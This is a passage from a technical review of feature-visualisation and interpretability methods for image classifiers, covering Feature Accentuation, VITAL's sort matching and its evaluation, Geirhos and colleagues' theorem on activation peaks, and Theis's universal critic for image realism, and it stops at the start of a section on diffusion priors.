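The method in *Feature Accentuation* keeps the search close to ordinary inputs. It starts from a photograph x₀ instead of noise, and changes it to maximise

s(x) − λ‖g(x) − g(x₀)‖

where g(x) is the list of activations in an early layer. At each step the program applies the same random crops and noise to both images before comparing them. If λ is too small, new patterns spread over the whole picture, and if it is too large, nothing visible changes.

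The penalty uses activations because pixel differences are a poor guide to what an image shows. For example, two plain grey images of 100 pixels, one with brightness 0.50 and the other 0.52, are a distance of 0.2 apart. An image with alternating stripes of the two greys is only 0.14 from either one, even though it is the only one of the three with a visible pattern. The optimiser can therefore add faint patterns with little increase in a pixel penalty. Early layers contain edge detectors, so a penalty on their activations discourages such patterns.

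To test whether the network, again Inception-V1, processed accentuated images normally, the researchers made 1,751 of them from photographs in 50 ImageNet classes, pushing each towards its own class. They repeated this for five values of λ. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between the activations of each accentuated image and those of photographs of the same class, excluding the one it came from.

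Conventional visualisations again scored poorly. On average, the accentuated images correlated more strongly with photographs of their class than those photographs did with one another, and the researchers call them "super-natural". Starting from a photograph was not enough by itself, because with λ at zero the activations drifted towards those of conventional visualisations. Strong penalties kept the early layers very close to natural but lowered the scores in later layers, so an intermediate λ worked best.

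An image can correlate above the natural level without being more faithful than a photograph. Suppose each photograph's activations combine a pattern shared by the whole class with details of its own, with equal variance in each part. Two photographs then have a correlation of 0.5. If accentuation doubles the shared pattern and leaves the details alone, the correlation with another photograph rises to 2/√10, or about 0.63. The accentuated image is more typical of its class, but the shared pattern can include background, such as grass if every cow in the class stands on it.

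The method also has an advantage on this check because its penalty rewards part of what the check measures. An unaltered photograph would score at the natural level, but the viewer would learn nothing new from it. *VITAL*'s main objective is to match photographs' intermediate activations, though its main comparisons use classification accuracy, FID, CLIP and human ratings.

These results still weaken the defender's reply, because they show that an optimiser can raise an output without pushing the intermediate activations far from normal. The evidence would be stronger if the accentuated images excited their outputs as much as conventional visualisations do, but the penalty probably prevents this.

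Accentuation can also mislead. When the researchers pushed a photograph of an iguana towards "school bus", one of the outputs the photograph inhibited most, bus-like features appeared. A viewer might think that the network had detected something bus-like in the iguana. The researchers therefore add a mask that hides regions with little influence on the unit, judged against many other photographs. An image without the feature can be masked entirely.

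They also ran an experiment with nearly 300 participants and 50 hidden units. For each unit, they chose an image patch that excited it strongly but was unlike the patch that excited it most. Participants then picked which of two new patches would excite the unit. Accuracy was 58.4% for those who saw the accentuated patch, 55.9% for those who saw the unit's most exciting patch, and 50.3% for those who saw neither. On 17 of the 50 units, the group without any explanation did best or tied for best. Natural processing made the units only slightly easier to predict in this experiment, though it may make an explanation more trustworthy.

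### Switching off the usual channels

A correlation between activations cannot show which of them produced the output. Two images might activate many of the same channels while a few other channels determine the output. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, add an intervention to address this, but they apply it to attribution maps, which mark the pixels of a photograph that mattered most to a prediction.

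A standard test of such a map restores the pixels of a blanked-out photograph in the order of importance given by the map, and records how strongly the network predicts the original class as the pixels are restored. Zhang and McMillan optimised maps for this score. Their maps scored better than any others in the study, but they were fragmented and noisy, and the partly restored photographs produced activations unlike those of the originals.

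To find out whether the high scores depended on the channels the network usually relies on, they took each original photograph and switched off channels in a late block of the network. They started with the channel that reduced the predicted probability most, then the next, until the probability fell below half its original value. They then repeated the pixel test with those channels off. The optimised maps kept 79% of their score on VGG16 and 82% on a ResNet50, while the other methods in the main comparison kept only 36–46%. Switching off the same number of random channels made almost no difference, so the effect depended on which channels were off.

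A researcher could do the same with feature visualisations by switching off the channels that photographs of cats depend on and measuring how much of a visualisation's "cat" score remains. If most of it remained, the image would be exciting the output largely through other channels. That would be more direct evidence than a low rank correlation. Scattered ears would also be less of a problem, because switching off a channel removes it at every position.

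This check has weaknesses too. Setting channels to zero can create internal states that no photograph would produce. A similar test on a vision transformer barely distinguished the optimised maps from two established methods. One of Zhang and McMillan's modified methods kept only 42% of its score on VGG16, similar to the ordinary methods, yet it could turn an all-black image into the requested class for 95% of the classes tested.

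### What a peak reveals about the rest of a function

A visualisation that passes every such check still shows only where a unit's activation is highest, and Geirhos and colleagues proved how little this reveals about other inputs. They assume an ideal search that finds the inputs with the highest and lowest activations, along with both values. A viewer must then use these to predict the unit's activation for any other input.

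Guessing halfway between a unit's minimum and maximum activation is never wrong by more than half the range. According to the theorem, no prediction method can guarantee a smaller error for a unit in an arbitrary neural network. No method can even be guaranteed to tell whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

A function with a single input x between 0 and 1 is enough to show why. Consider

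f₁(x) = max(0, 2x − 1) and f₂(x) = min(1, 2x)

The first function stays at 0 until x reaches 0.5 and then climbs to 1. The second climbs to 1 by the time x reaches 0.5 and then stays there. For both, a search could return a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, so their "visualisations" would be identical. But at x = 0.5 the first function is 0 and the second is 1, so any single prediction of the value there must be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Both functions are simple enough for a tiny network to compute. Neither ever decreases, so knowing that the unit has this property would not help.

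Limiting how fast the activation can change, which is the Lipschitz property that LipSim uses, helps if the limit is low enough. If the activation can change by at most 1.2 times the change in x, both functions above are ruled out, because their steepest slope is 2. At x = 0.5 the activation must then be at least 1 − 0.6 and at most 0 + 0.6, so a guess of 0.5 is wrong by no more than 0.1. If the limit is 2 or higher, both functions are possible again and the limit no longer helps. Ordinary image classifiers change too fast to benefit, since adversarial changes too small to see can overturn their outputs. Adversarial training makes networks less sensitive, but it doesn't provide a known limit for every possible image.

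The theorem extends, as Geirhos and colleagues note, to the photographs that excite a unit most, because two functions can share their highest few points and differ everywhere else. Even good prediction over many photographs does not guarantee that a model has identified the right features. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to predict the firing of neurons in a macaque's visual cortex. Both models predicted responses to photographs about equally well. The researchers then used accentuation to make series of images that each model predicted would raise or lower the firing in steps. At the five most reliable recording sites, the average correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.86 for the adversarially trained model and 0.47 for the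 ordinary one. In a second monkey, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.31 respectively.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that predictions will be correct, but it does not establish how often they fail for networks trained in practice. Viewers in the earlier experiments predicted units' responses better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction, since for every unit that a viewer predicts correctly there could be another with the same visualisation that the viewer would get wrong. They leave open whether training tends to produce units of the first kind. The human results suggest that it often does, at least for photographs at the extremes of a unit's range.

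The theory also suggests that units should be easier to understand if they are closer to linear. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with human data on 84 Inception-V1 units. Starting from photographs that activate each unit, they measured how much the gradient's direction changed between successive optimisation steps. People predicted units more accurately when the direction changed less over the first few steps (rank correlation −0.36). A second measure, how far the whole optimisation path deviated from a straight line, showed no relationship with human accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary.

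## VITAL: matching the feature statistics of real images

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether a visualisation's activations resemble those of photographs. In *VITAL*, Ada Görgün, Bernt Schiele and Jonas Fischer (2025) optimise images for that resemblance instead of for a higher activation of the target unit. Their program starts from noise and changes the image until its activations in several layers have roughly the same distribution as those of real reference images.

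For a class output, the references are 50 random training photographs of the class. For a hidden unit, the program cuts the training photographs into patches and keeps the 50 that activate the unit most, with at most one from each photograph.

### Sort matching on three numbers

The program must compare two sets of activations while ignoring where each activation occurs in the image. Otherwise, the result would have to copy a photograph's layout. Görgün and colleagues use sort matching, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) applied to style transfer (repainting one picture in the style of another) in *Exact Feature Distribution Matching for Arbitrary Style Transfer and Domain Generalization*.

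Suppose a channel's map has only three positions. The synthetic image's activations are (5, 1, 3) and a reference photograph's are (2, 8, 4). The program sorts the reference values into 2, 4, 8 and assigns them in the order of the synthetic ones, so the largest goes to the first position, the smallest to the second and the middle one to the third. The target is then (8, 2, 4), and the loss is

[(5 − 8)² + (1 − 2)² + (3 − 4)²] / 3 = 11/3 ≈ 3.67

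Reducing the loss means raising all three activations, the first one most, and backpropagation computes the pixel changes that do this. Comparing the original lists position by position would have given a loss of 59/3 (about 19.67), mainly because the photograph's strongest activation is in a different place. With several references, the program sorts each list and averages the smallest values, then the next smallest, and so on. Adding a second reference of (0, 6, 3) would change the target values from 2, 4, 8 to 1, 3.5, 7.

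This loss discourages the repetition seen in images from older methods. If a channel that detects eyes has activations of 0, 0 and 9 in a photograph, an image with eyes everywhere might have 9, 9 and 9. The repeated eyes would score higher in a search that maximises the channel's average, but sort matching gives them a loss of 54.

Sorting each channel separately also discards information about position, so nothing directly requires an eye to be inside a face. Matching later layers restores some of the arrangement. When Görgün and colleagues matched only the early blocks of a ResNet50, they got colours and textures, while deeper blocks added shapes and more fine-grained noise. They use five blocks together for class outputs. Some animals, such as a Persian cat, still had an unrealistic structure, which they attribute to the loss. People also found complicated subjects, such as an ambulance,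 hard to interpret.

Hand-designed priors have not disappeared either. The full loss is

L = L_sort + α₁·TV(x) + α₂·‖x‖

where L_sort is the sort-matching loss summed over the layers, and the other terms are the familiar total variation and L2 penalties. The program also jitters the image at every step and applies a transparency mask like MACO's. Zhou and colleagues group VITAL with activation maximisation and list artefacts of regularisation as a weakness of the whole group, although VITAL replaces the maximisation itself.

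### Removing the background with relevance scores

Reference patches that excite a beak detector may often contain grass, and matching their activations would copy the grass too. For hidden units, VITAL therefore matches each activation multiplied by its relevance, an estimate of how much that activation contributed to the unit's response. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) calculates relevance by dividing the unit's activation among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, then dividing each share among the inputs one layer further back.

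Suppose an ear detector sums two channels, with a weight of 2 on an ear channel and 0 on a grass channel. If their activations are 3 and 5, the detector's activation is 6, all from the ear channel. The target in plain matching includes both the 3 and the 5. Multiplying each activation by its relevance (6 for ear, 0 for grass) gives 18 and 0, so the grass no longer has to appear.

An image can contain grass and still meet a target of zero, as long as the grass contributes nothing. But the search starts from noise, and adding grass would do little to improve the match. If the unit does use grass, the grass will have high relevance and should stay. All this depends on LRP estimating the contributions correctly. Görgün and colleagues also tried replacing LRP with another attribution method, but compared the results only by eye.

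### DeepInversion, the closest competitor

DeepInversion comes from Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, who wanted to train a new network from an old one without access to the original photographs. Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each channel and store a running mean and variance from training. DeepInversion uses these stored numbers in place of reference photographs. For a batch of synthetic images, it minimises

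class loss + TV and L2 penalties + α Σₗ (‖μₗ − mₗ‖ + ‖σₗ² − vₗ‖)

Here μₗ and σₗ² are the channels' means and variances over the batch in layer l, and mₗ and vₗ are the stored values. The stored values describe the whole training set, so the class loss has to determine what each image shows.

Different distributions can also have the same mean and variance. DeepInversion's feature term therefore cannot distinguish the two earlier sets of numbers that had an FID of zero, whereas sort matching gives them a loss of 1. DeepInversion also requires batch normalisation, which vision transformers lack, and it makes images only for classes.

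### Accuracy, FID and recognition by CLIP

Görgün and colleagues made three images for each ImageNet class in each of five networks and compared the methods on accuracy, FID and recognition by CLIP. Accuracy is the share of images that the network under study assigns to the intended class. For the CLIP score, a program puts each class name into 80 phrases such as "a photo of a tiger", averages CLIP's representations of them, and checks whether the intended class is the closest match to the image. The supplement to *VITAL* gives FID in two feature spaces:

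| Network | Images | Accuracy | FID, network's own features | FID, ResNet50 features | Recognised by CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 2017 method | 21.30% | 422.44 | 422.44 | 6.73% |
| | MACO | 29.43% | 360.74 | 360.74 | 12.87% |
| | DeepInversion | 100% | 35.76 | 35.76 | 29.90% |
| | VITAL | 99.90% | 58.79 | 58.79 | 66.62% |
| | Photographs | – | – | – | 69.11% |
| DenseNet121 | 2017 method | 15.53% | 1.63 | 409.89 | 4.87% |
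| | MACO | 9.20% | 1.80 | 418.60 | 9.33% |
| | DeepInversion | 100% | 0.20 | 93.26 | 10.00% |
| | VITAL | 99.93% | 0.27 | 79.40 | 58.70% |
| | Photographs | – | – | – | 70.64% |

The photographs are ones that the network had classified correctly.

MACO maximises a class's logit, yet it often produces an image that the network assigns to another class. Görgün and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant features. For example, one MACO image of a Maltese dog got a probability of 41% for "silky terrier" and 20% for "coral reef". But in MACO's own benchmark, other classifiers recognised 64% to 91% of its images. The benchmark covered different networks, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a gap this large suggests the settings or the implementation matter too.

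Images can score high accuracy without being readable. Plug-In Inversion, another method in the comparison, reached 100% accuracy on a ConvNeXt network, but CLIP recognised only 1.97% of its images.

### Why FID and CLIP disagree

For ResNet50, DeepInversion has the better FID (35.76 against 58.79), yet CLIP recognises less than half as many of its images. DenseNet121 seems to show the same reversal, with FIDs of 0.20 and 0.27.

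The DenseNet121 result depends on the feature space. Görgün and colleagues write that they calculated FID from ResNet50's second-to-last layer, but the values in their main table come from the features of whichever network they were visualising. On ResNet50's features, VITAL has the better FID for DenseNet121 as well, 79.40 against 93.26, and the reversal disappears. (None of these values uses the standard Inception-v3 features, so they are not comparable with the FIDs in MACO's benchmark.)

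DeepInversion therefore leads only when the features come from the network it optimised against. Its images may match photographs in that network's features without looking like photographs, as some of Nanda and colleagues' images did. A map of ResNet50's features for five dog breeds fits this explanation. DeepInversion's images landed in the right clusters, but Görgün and colleagues found it hard to recognise a dog in them.

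The variety of the images may also partly explain the FID scores. DeepInversion explicitly matches means and variances over a batch, which improves FID. VITAL averages its references, which favours typical images, so its images probably vary less than photographs do. Its results with different numbers of references are consistent with this. With five references per class, VITAL had an FID of 40.30 and CLIP recognised 57.60% of its images. With 50, FID worsened to 58.79 while recognition rose to 66.62%. Scoring the ResNet50 images with a third network's features would help to separate the two explanations.

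CLIP's scores are also an imperfect measure of realism. For the vision transformer ViT-L-16, CLIP recognised 68.17% of VITAL's images but only 64.78% of the photographs. VITAL's images were surely not more natural than photographs, so the score must depend on something else, probably how typical an image is of its class.

Recognition rates also depend on which outside model is used to measure them. Yin and colleagues reported that four other ImageNet classifiers recognised 80–94% of DeepInversion's images from a ResNet-50, far more than CLIP's 29.90%. Yin and colleagues' images may have been better, because they optimised 1,216 at a time and Görgün and colleagues only 64. CLIP's recognition rate fell to 4.73% when images were optimised one at a time. ImageNet classifiers may also share non-robust features that CLIP relies on less. *MixMix*, a paper on compressing networks without their training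 data, likewise describes images inverted from one model as biased and unable to generalise to another.

### Is the evaluation circular?

VITAL optimises feature statistics, which FID also measures. For ResNet50 the two overlap almost completely, because the features for FID are averages of the last block's maps, which VITAL matches directly. A good FID here therefore mostly shows that the optimisation succeeded. Görgün and colleagues concede that the metric is "aligned with our optimization".

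The FIDs for the other four networks are better evidence, because they were computed on ResNet50's features and ResNet50 was not used to make those images. VITAL had the lowest FID for all four. For ViT-L-16, its FID was 128.02, compared with MACO's 371.54. VITAL did best on every network when measured with CLIP, which is also independent of the optimisation.

These results rebut the objection that VITAL merely exploits one network's features, but not the objection that its reference images already show what the visualisation is supposed to show. If a method simply returned one of the reference photographs, CLIP would recognise it about 69% of the time and people could easily name it, but nobody would learn anything about the network. VITAL doesn't copy photographs, but it does use detailed information about each class, whereas MACO uses only the average strength of each frequency.

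When Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs from outside the class to the reference set, CLIP's recognition of the resulting images dropped from 66.62% to 47.30%, while ResNet50 still classified 99.93% of them correctly. The network was the same in both conditions, so the loss of recognisability came from the references.

### The two user studies

Görgün and colleagues also tested VITAL on 58 volunteers, who completed three tasks:

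- Given a class name, they rated from 1 to 5 how well each method's image reflected it, for ten classes.
- Given image crops that strongly excite a hidden unit, they rated how well images from VITAL and MACO reflected the crops, for ten units.
- Given only a synthetic image, they described it in a word or short phrase, for nine images. A text encoder then measured how close the description was to the class name.

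In both rating tasks, VITAL received about ten times as many scores of 4 or 5 as the other methods. In the description task, its median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than theirs. Even at the 5th percentile, its similarity was close to 0.5, compared with about 0.25 for the others.

The first task reveals the answer, and Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that this is a source of bias. The second is circular in much the same way as FID, because participants compare VITAL's image with the kind of crops it was optimised to match. The description task avoids both problems and is the best evidence that people understand what VITAL's images depict.

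For a second study, they recruited 42 people and used the occlusion task from the earlier experiments, with four class outputs and nine hidden units in a ResNet50:

| Method | Correct, class outputs | Correct, hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.24% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | not applicable |
| MACO | 92.86% | 88.89% |
| 2017 method | 90.48% | 87.30% |

The percentages are based on 42 answers per method for the classes and 126 for the hidden units. VITAL's lead over MACO is three answers for the classes and eight for the hidden units, which could easily be luck. The trials also seem to have been easy, since viewers with images from the 2017 method were right only 67% of the time in 2021. Without a group that saw no visualisations, we can't tell how much any of the images helped.

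None of the methods produces photorealistic images. Görgün and colleagues compare some of VITAL's images to Édouard Manet's paintings and argue that this does not make them less interpretable, since people can understand what a painting expresses. The description task supports this argument, because people could tell what most of the images showed. A metric of perceptual realism would still penalise the images for looking painterly.

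### Does recognising the class show what the network uses?

Görgün and colleagues normally use relevance weighting only for hidden units, so the images that did so well with CLIP and with viewers were made by matching unweighted activations. They also tried weighting on class outputs. Their image for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, shows the whole mushroom without weighting but loses the stem with it, and they conclude that the network relies only on the cap and the colour of the spore print. They describe this as a trade-off between human interpretability and faithfulness to the network's reasoning.

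If the LRP result for the agaric is correct, the more recognisable image is also more misleading. A viewer may assume that the network uses the stem, when it appears only because photographs of mushrooms contain stems. CLIP would probably give the complete mushroom a higher score, and people would probably find it easier to name. Recognition tests therefore cannot show which parts the network uses, and may even give higher scores to images with added parts that it ignores.

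The results for hidden units are more directly about the network. For 90 units in ResNet50, Görgün and colleagues compared the activations produced by synthetic images with those produced by the 50 photographs that excite each unit most. They report the area under the curve, the chance that a random synthetic image excites the unit more than a random one of these photographs. It was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for the 2017 method and 0.26 for MACO, so VITAL's images excite the units about as strongly as the best photographs. The low figures for the other two methods are puzzling, since Borowski and colleagues' synthetic images had activated GoogLeNet's units about ten times as strongly as photographs. Strong activation alone does not show which parts of an image cause it.

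VITAL can also make separate images for a unit that responds to unrelated things. For example, one ResNet50 channel responds to both mattresses and race cars. VITAL sorts 1,000 real patches into groups and makes an image from each group, so a viewer sees two clear subjects where MACO gives one confusing mixture. This is useful, but the grouping of real patches separates the subjects before synthesis begins.

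A simple control, running VITAL on an untrained network, would show how much the trained network contributes. *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* (2025) applies a different visualisation method to a vision transformer with random weights, to check that the patterns in its other images come from what the networks learned. Görgün and colleagues report no such test. With the same 50 photographs of agarics and an untrained ResNet50, VITAL would probably still reproduce some of the photographs' colours and textures. If viewers could recognise a mushroom in the result, the photographs would explain much of why VITAL's images are readable.

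## What it would take to measure the realism of a single image

The evaluations of MACO and VITAL measured realism mostly by comparing whole sets of images or by checking whether another network recognised the intended class. Neither approach helps a researcher who wants to know how natural a single picture of one hidden unit is. In *What makes an image realistic?*, Theis (2024) looks for a function U that scores a single image, with a low value if it is realistic and a high value if it is unrealistic.

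Theis counts an image as realistic if it is a plausible sample from a distribution P, which describes how likely some process is to produce each possible image. A scan of a handwritten digit is realistic if P describes handwritten digits, but not if P describes photographs of natural scenes. Modern image generators approximate P for photographs fairly well, but Theis argues that an image's probability under a good generator is not enough to measure its realism, and uses coin tosses to explain why.

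### Why the most probable image is not realistic

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone tosses it 1,000 times. Heads is more likely on every toss, so the single most probable sequence is 1,000 heads, with a probability of about 2⁻⁷³⁷. Any particular sequence with 600 heads has a probability of only about 2⁻⁹⁷¹. But there are about 2⁹⁶⁶ sequences with exactly 600 heads and only one with 1,000, so the number of heads will be between 570 and 630 about 95% of the time. Anyone who saw 1,000 heads would suspect something was wrong.

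Counting the heads would expose this fault but miss others, such as the pattern HHHTT repeated 200 times, which has exactly 600 heads. Testing for every possible pattern doesn't help either, because each sequence is extremely improbable, and a researcher who rejected improbable patterns would reject every sequence.

Image generators show the same gap between probability and realism. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, studied diffusion models, which generate a picture by gradually removing noise. They altered the procedure to favour images with a higher likelihood (the probability density the model assigns to an image) and got blurry pictures and cartoon-like drawings, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring photographs of faces always raised their likelihood. Across 1,344 face images, likelihood had a 97% correlation with how small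 the image became when compressed as a PNG. The correlation is so high partly because six sevenths of these images were blurred, some heavily, but it suggests that likelihood largely measures a lack of detail. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) describes the same tendency in another kind of model, which generally assigns smoother images a higher probability than textured ones.

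### Typicality

Real sequences of tosses are not the most probable ones, but nearly all of them have roughly the same probability per toss. With the 60% coin, each head contributes 0.737 to −log₂ P and each tail contributes 1.322. The average is 0.971 bits per toss, which is the coin's entropy. A sequence is typical if its own average is close to the entropy, and the longer the sequence, the more likely it is to be typical. This suggests scoring an image by

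|−log P(x) − H|

where H is the entropy of P. For 1,000 tosses H is 971 bits, so the all-heads sequence scores 234 and a sequence with 600 heads scores 0.

This score would penalise images that are too probable, such as the blurry ones, but it would still accept many unrealistic ones. A run of 600 heads followed by 400 tails scores 0, just like a well-mixed sequence. With a fair coin, all sequences of 1,000 tosses have the same probability, so even 1,000 heads is typical. Theis gives a similar example in which P describes pure noise, with every pixel drawn independently from a bell curve. The probability of an image then depends only on the sum of its squared pixel values. A program that optimised for typicality would adjust only the contrast, so a photograph with the right contrast would pass as noise.

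Typicality is therefore necessary for realism but not sufficient. Theis argues that probability and typicality are both the wrong measures, because they describe how x would behave if it had come from P, whereas judging realism means determining whether it did.

### Why a distance between distributions does not help

FID compares two sets of images, so it provides little information about any one of them. In the single-feature version, suppose the feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in photographs. A set containing only one image has a standard deviation of 0, so an image with feature value x has an FID of x² + 1. An ordinary photograph with a value of 1 scores 2, while the best possible score, 1, goes to an image that is exactly average. In a large set, one bad image barely changes the FID. Replacing one of 10,000 natural images with one whose value is 10 would raise it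 by less than 0.0001.

Hamdi, Wagner and Gündüz (2025), in *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism*, point out that people quickly notice what is wrong with a single image, but could not tell whether images were drawn from the full range of natural images or picked at random from a very large fixed collection.

### The universal critic

Theis's proposal, the universal critic, comes from algorithmic information theory, which studies what makes a sequence of bits random:

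U(x) = −log P(x) − K(x)

Here the logarithm is to base 2, and K(x) is the algorithmic (or Kolmogorov) complexity of x, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. The first term, −log P(x), is approximately the number of bits needed to store x using the best compression scheme for samples from P. If x came from P, a much shorter description rarely exists, so the two terms nearly cancel. A large U means that x has some regularity that P does not explain.

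These are approximate values for 1,000 tosses of the 60% coin, assuming that a program for a simple pattern takes about 50 bits:

| Sequence | −log P | Distance from entropy | K | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 737 | 234 | 50 | 687 |
| 600 heads, then 400 tails | 971 | 0 | 50 | 921 |
| Well-mixed, with 600 heads | 971 | 0 | 971 | 0 |

Probability favours the first sequence and typicality cannot separate the other two, but U is low only for the well-mixed one. If P describes photographs, U would be high for a flat grey image, which is probable but takes very few bits to describe. U would also be high for television static, which takes many bits to describe but is so improbable as a photograph that −log P is even larger. A photograph copied from the training data would count as realistic, because its description is long.

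The formula can also be read as comparing the hypothesis that x came from P with the hypothesis that some other computable process produced it. Apart from a constant, K(x) equals −log S(x), where S is a weighted average of all the probability distributions that a program can compute, with more weight on simpler ones. U(x) is then log S(x) − log P(x). Theis also shows that U is at least as sensitive as any other computable test of this kind, apart from a constant that depends on the test. For a single picture, that constant could be large.

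No program can calculate K(x) for every image. Confirming that a description is the shortest would require running every shorter program to see whether any outputs x. Some of those programs never stop, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. Any compressed file gives an upper limit on K(x), but a much shorter description may exist.

### How it differs from a discriminator

The discriminator that Dosovitskiy and Brox trained alongside their generator is also a critic. An ideal critic of this kind scores an image by log q(x) − log P(x), plus a constant, where q is the distribution of the generator's current output. Whenever the generator changes, q changes too, so the critic needs more training. Theis blames this for the instability of adversarial training. The universal critic uses S in place of q. Theis calls it universal because it stays the same whatever produced the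 image.

The disadvantage is that a single image may not be enough to expose a complicated process. Suppose that describing a faulty generator takes a million bits, and that its images differ from P by an average of 10,000 bits each. One image is then not guaranteed to reveal the fault. Theis therefore defines a batched critic, which scores several images from the same source together and divides the bits needed to describe the source among them. With 200 images, the description takes 5,000 bits per image, so the average score per image must be at least 5,000. As the batch grows, the average score approaches the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how the generator's distribution differs from P.

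Theis considers this a better model of human viewers than either a score for isolated images or a distance between distributions. People who rate generated images usually see a series of them. A generator that always produced the same excellent photograph would fool them only at first.

### Practical approximations

The simplest approximation replaces K(x) with the size of a compressed file, such as a PNG. Theis cites a 2020 study by Serrà and colleagues, who investigated why generative models sometimes assign a higher probability to images from an unfamiliar dataset than to images like their training data. Subtracting the compressed size from −log P(x) almost eliminated the problem. The results of Karczewski and colleagues suggest that this works because much of the variation in likelihood reflects how compressible an image is.

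Hamdi and colleagues show that any suitable lossless compressor yields a valid critic in this way. They define a critic so that the average of 2^score over genuine samples from P is at most 1. A genuine sample therefore has at most a 2⁻²⁰ chance, about one in a million, of scoring 20 bits or more. This bound gives a single image's score a clear meaning if P is exact, but it is not guaranteed to hold when a generator only approximates P.

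Theis sees another approximation in score distillation sampling, a technique that uses a diffusion model to help create 3D objects from text. On its own, the technique optimises for probable images and produces blurry scenes. It works well only with strong guidance, which pushes the image towards being probable for the given text and away from being probable for images in general. This resembles the universal critic, with images for all other texts serving as S. Theis offers this resemblance as an explanation for the technique's success, but the paper doesn't test it experimentally. The results also tend to be oversaturated, and Theis suggests choosing the alternatives more deliberately.

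### Critics in image compression

A lossy compressor discards some detail, and its designers want the restored picture to look realistic as well as resemble the original. In one established theory, the distribution of restored pictures must match the distribution of originals. The theory predicts that the best results require the sender and receiver to share a long string of random bits, which can be much longer than the compressed file. But Hamdi and Gündüz (2026) write in *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination* that no existing neural compressor has been reported to need one.

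Hamdi and colleagues (2025) explain the discrepancy by judging the restored data directly, using every computable critic. One critic might count the heads in a sequence of coin tosses. Another might measure the longest run of heads, which is usually about 10 in 1,000 fair tosses. When people make up random sequences, their runs are too short. Each critic's average score must stay bounded as the data get longer.

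They prove that shared random bits do not help under this requirement, as long as the number of items examined together does not grow exponentially with item length. If the batch grows fast enough, the critics in effect have access to the whole distribution, and the older theory applies again. The main theorems assume that the symbols in the data are independent, unlike the pixels of a photograph, and the paper reports no experiments with images or viewers.

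These proofs work even though nobody can compute the universal critic. They only have to show that the restored data would satisfy it, because the data must then satisfy every weaker critic too, and Hamdi and colleagues count a human observer among these. Scoring a single image, however, requires something that can be computed. Hamdi and Gündüz suggest that a sufficiently rich collection of simple critics may be a strong model of realism even if each is inadequate alone.

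### Scoring one optimised picture

None of these works discusses feature visualisation, so their implications for a visualisation score have to be inferred. The most direct is that setting the regulariser R to −log P(x) to make images natural would draw the search towards the blurry and cartoon-like pictures that have the highest likelihood, even if P were perfect. Zhou and colleagues avoid searching for a peak by sampling from a diffusion model guided towards strong activation.

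A better score would penalise images that are too simple as well as those that are too noisy. Subtracting the PNG size from −log P(x) is a crude way to do this, and may be useful for screening finished pictures. Using it as R would be riskier, because an optimiser could exploit patterns that PNG compresses badly even though a short program could generate them. Theis leaves open whether a differentiable version could be robust enough for optimisation.

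A universal critic would also be stricter than researchers want. A network's weights, a recipe and a short random seed are enough to reproduce a visualisation exactly. GoogLeNet's weights take up about 218 million bits at 32 bits each, far more than one picture, so this description doesn't help detect a single image. But pictures of all its roughly 7,000 units would take up 8.4 billion bits uncompressed, and probably well over 218 million even with excellent compression. A universal critic scoring them as a batch would therefore give them a high score, marking them as unrealistic, even if each could pass for a photograph.

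A low U would not make a visualisation informative either, since any ordinary photograph would have one too.

### Realism for people

Theis defines realism for an idealised observer, and hopes that the definition matches human perception because people face a similar task. Given enough evidence, the universal critic would detect any fault that people notice, but also many that they miss. Theis suggests modelling human limits by including fewer alternatives in S, but does not work out which to include.

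*Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026) compared 25 image and video generators with people's ratings of how natural pictures looked, using each generator's prediction error as a stand-in for −log P. For single images, the error barely predicted the ratings, with median correlations between −0.20 and 0.24. Fukiage then compared pairs of pictures that differed in one respect, such as a face before and after its eyes and mouth were turned upside down. For these pairs, the change in error tracked the change in ratings, with correlations of up to 0.84 for faces and 0.64 for scenes with altered lighting.

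Both pictures in a pair have nearly the same content, so subtracting one error from the other removes most of the effect of complexity, which is also what subtracting K(x) is meant to do. A feature visualisation, however, has no natural original to compare it with.

Even with pairs, the generators' errors did not match human judgement for some faults. People objected strongly to reflections of slightly the wrong colour, but these barely changed the generators' errors. Larger models were more sensitive to faulty reflections, but were no better than smaller ones at matching people's judgements of which reflections looked unnatural. A more accurate P may therefore not bring a realism score closer to human judgement.

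## Diffusion models as the image prior

In May 2026 Zhou and colleagues proposed energy-guided diffusion posterior sampling (EnergyDPS), which samples a varied set of images instead of searching for the most probable one. It uses a diffusion model to generate natural-looking images and steers each one towards exciting the chosen unit.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

A diffusion model is a network that has learned to remove noise from pictures. During training, a program mixes a photograph x₀ with random noise ε:

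xᵢ = √aᵢ · x₀ + √(1 − aᵢ) · ε

The number aᵢ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as i increases, so the later versions are almost pure noise. The network learns to estimate the noise in each version. Suppose aᵢ is 0.64, a pixel's true value is 0.5 and its noise is 1. The noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. If the network estimates the noise as 0.9, the program estimates the clean pixel as (1.0 − 0.6 × 0.9)/0.8 = 0.575.

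A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from pure noise. At each step it estimates the clean picture, moves slightly towards that estimate and adds a small amount of fresh noise. The early estimates are blurry because many different photographs could have produced the same very noisy picture. Because the noise is random, each run ends in a different picture, and the pictures approximately follow the distribution p(x) of the training photographs. EnergyDPS uses a diffusion model trained on ImageNet.

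### The tilted distribution

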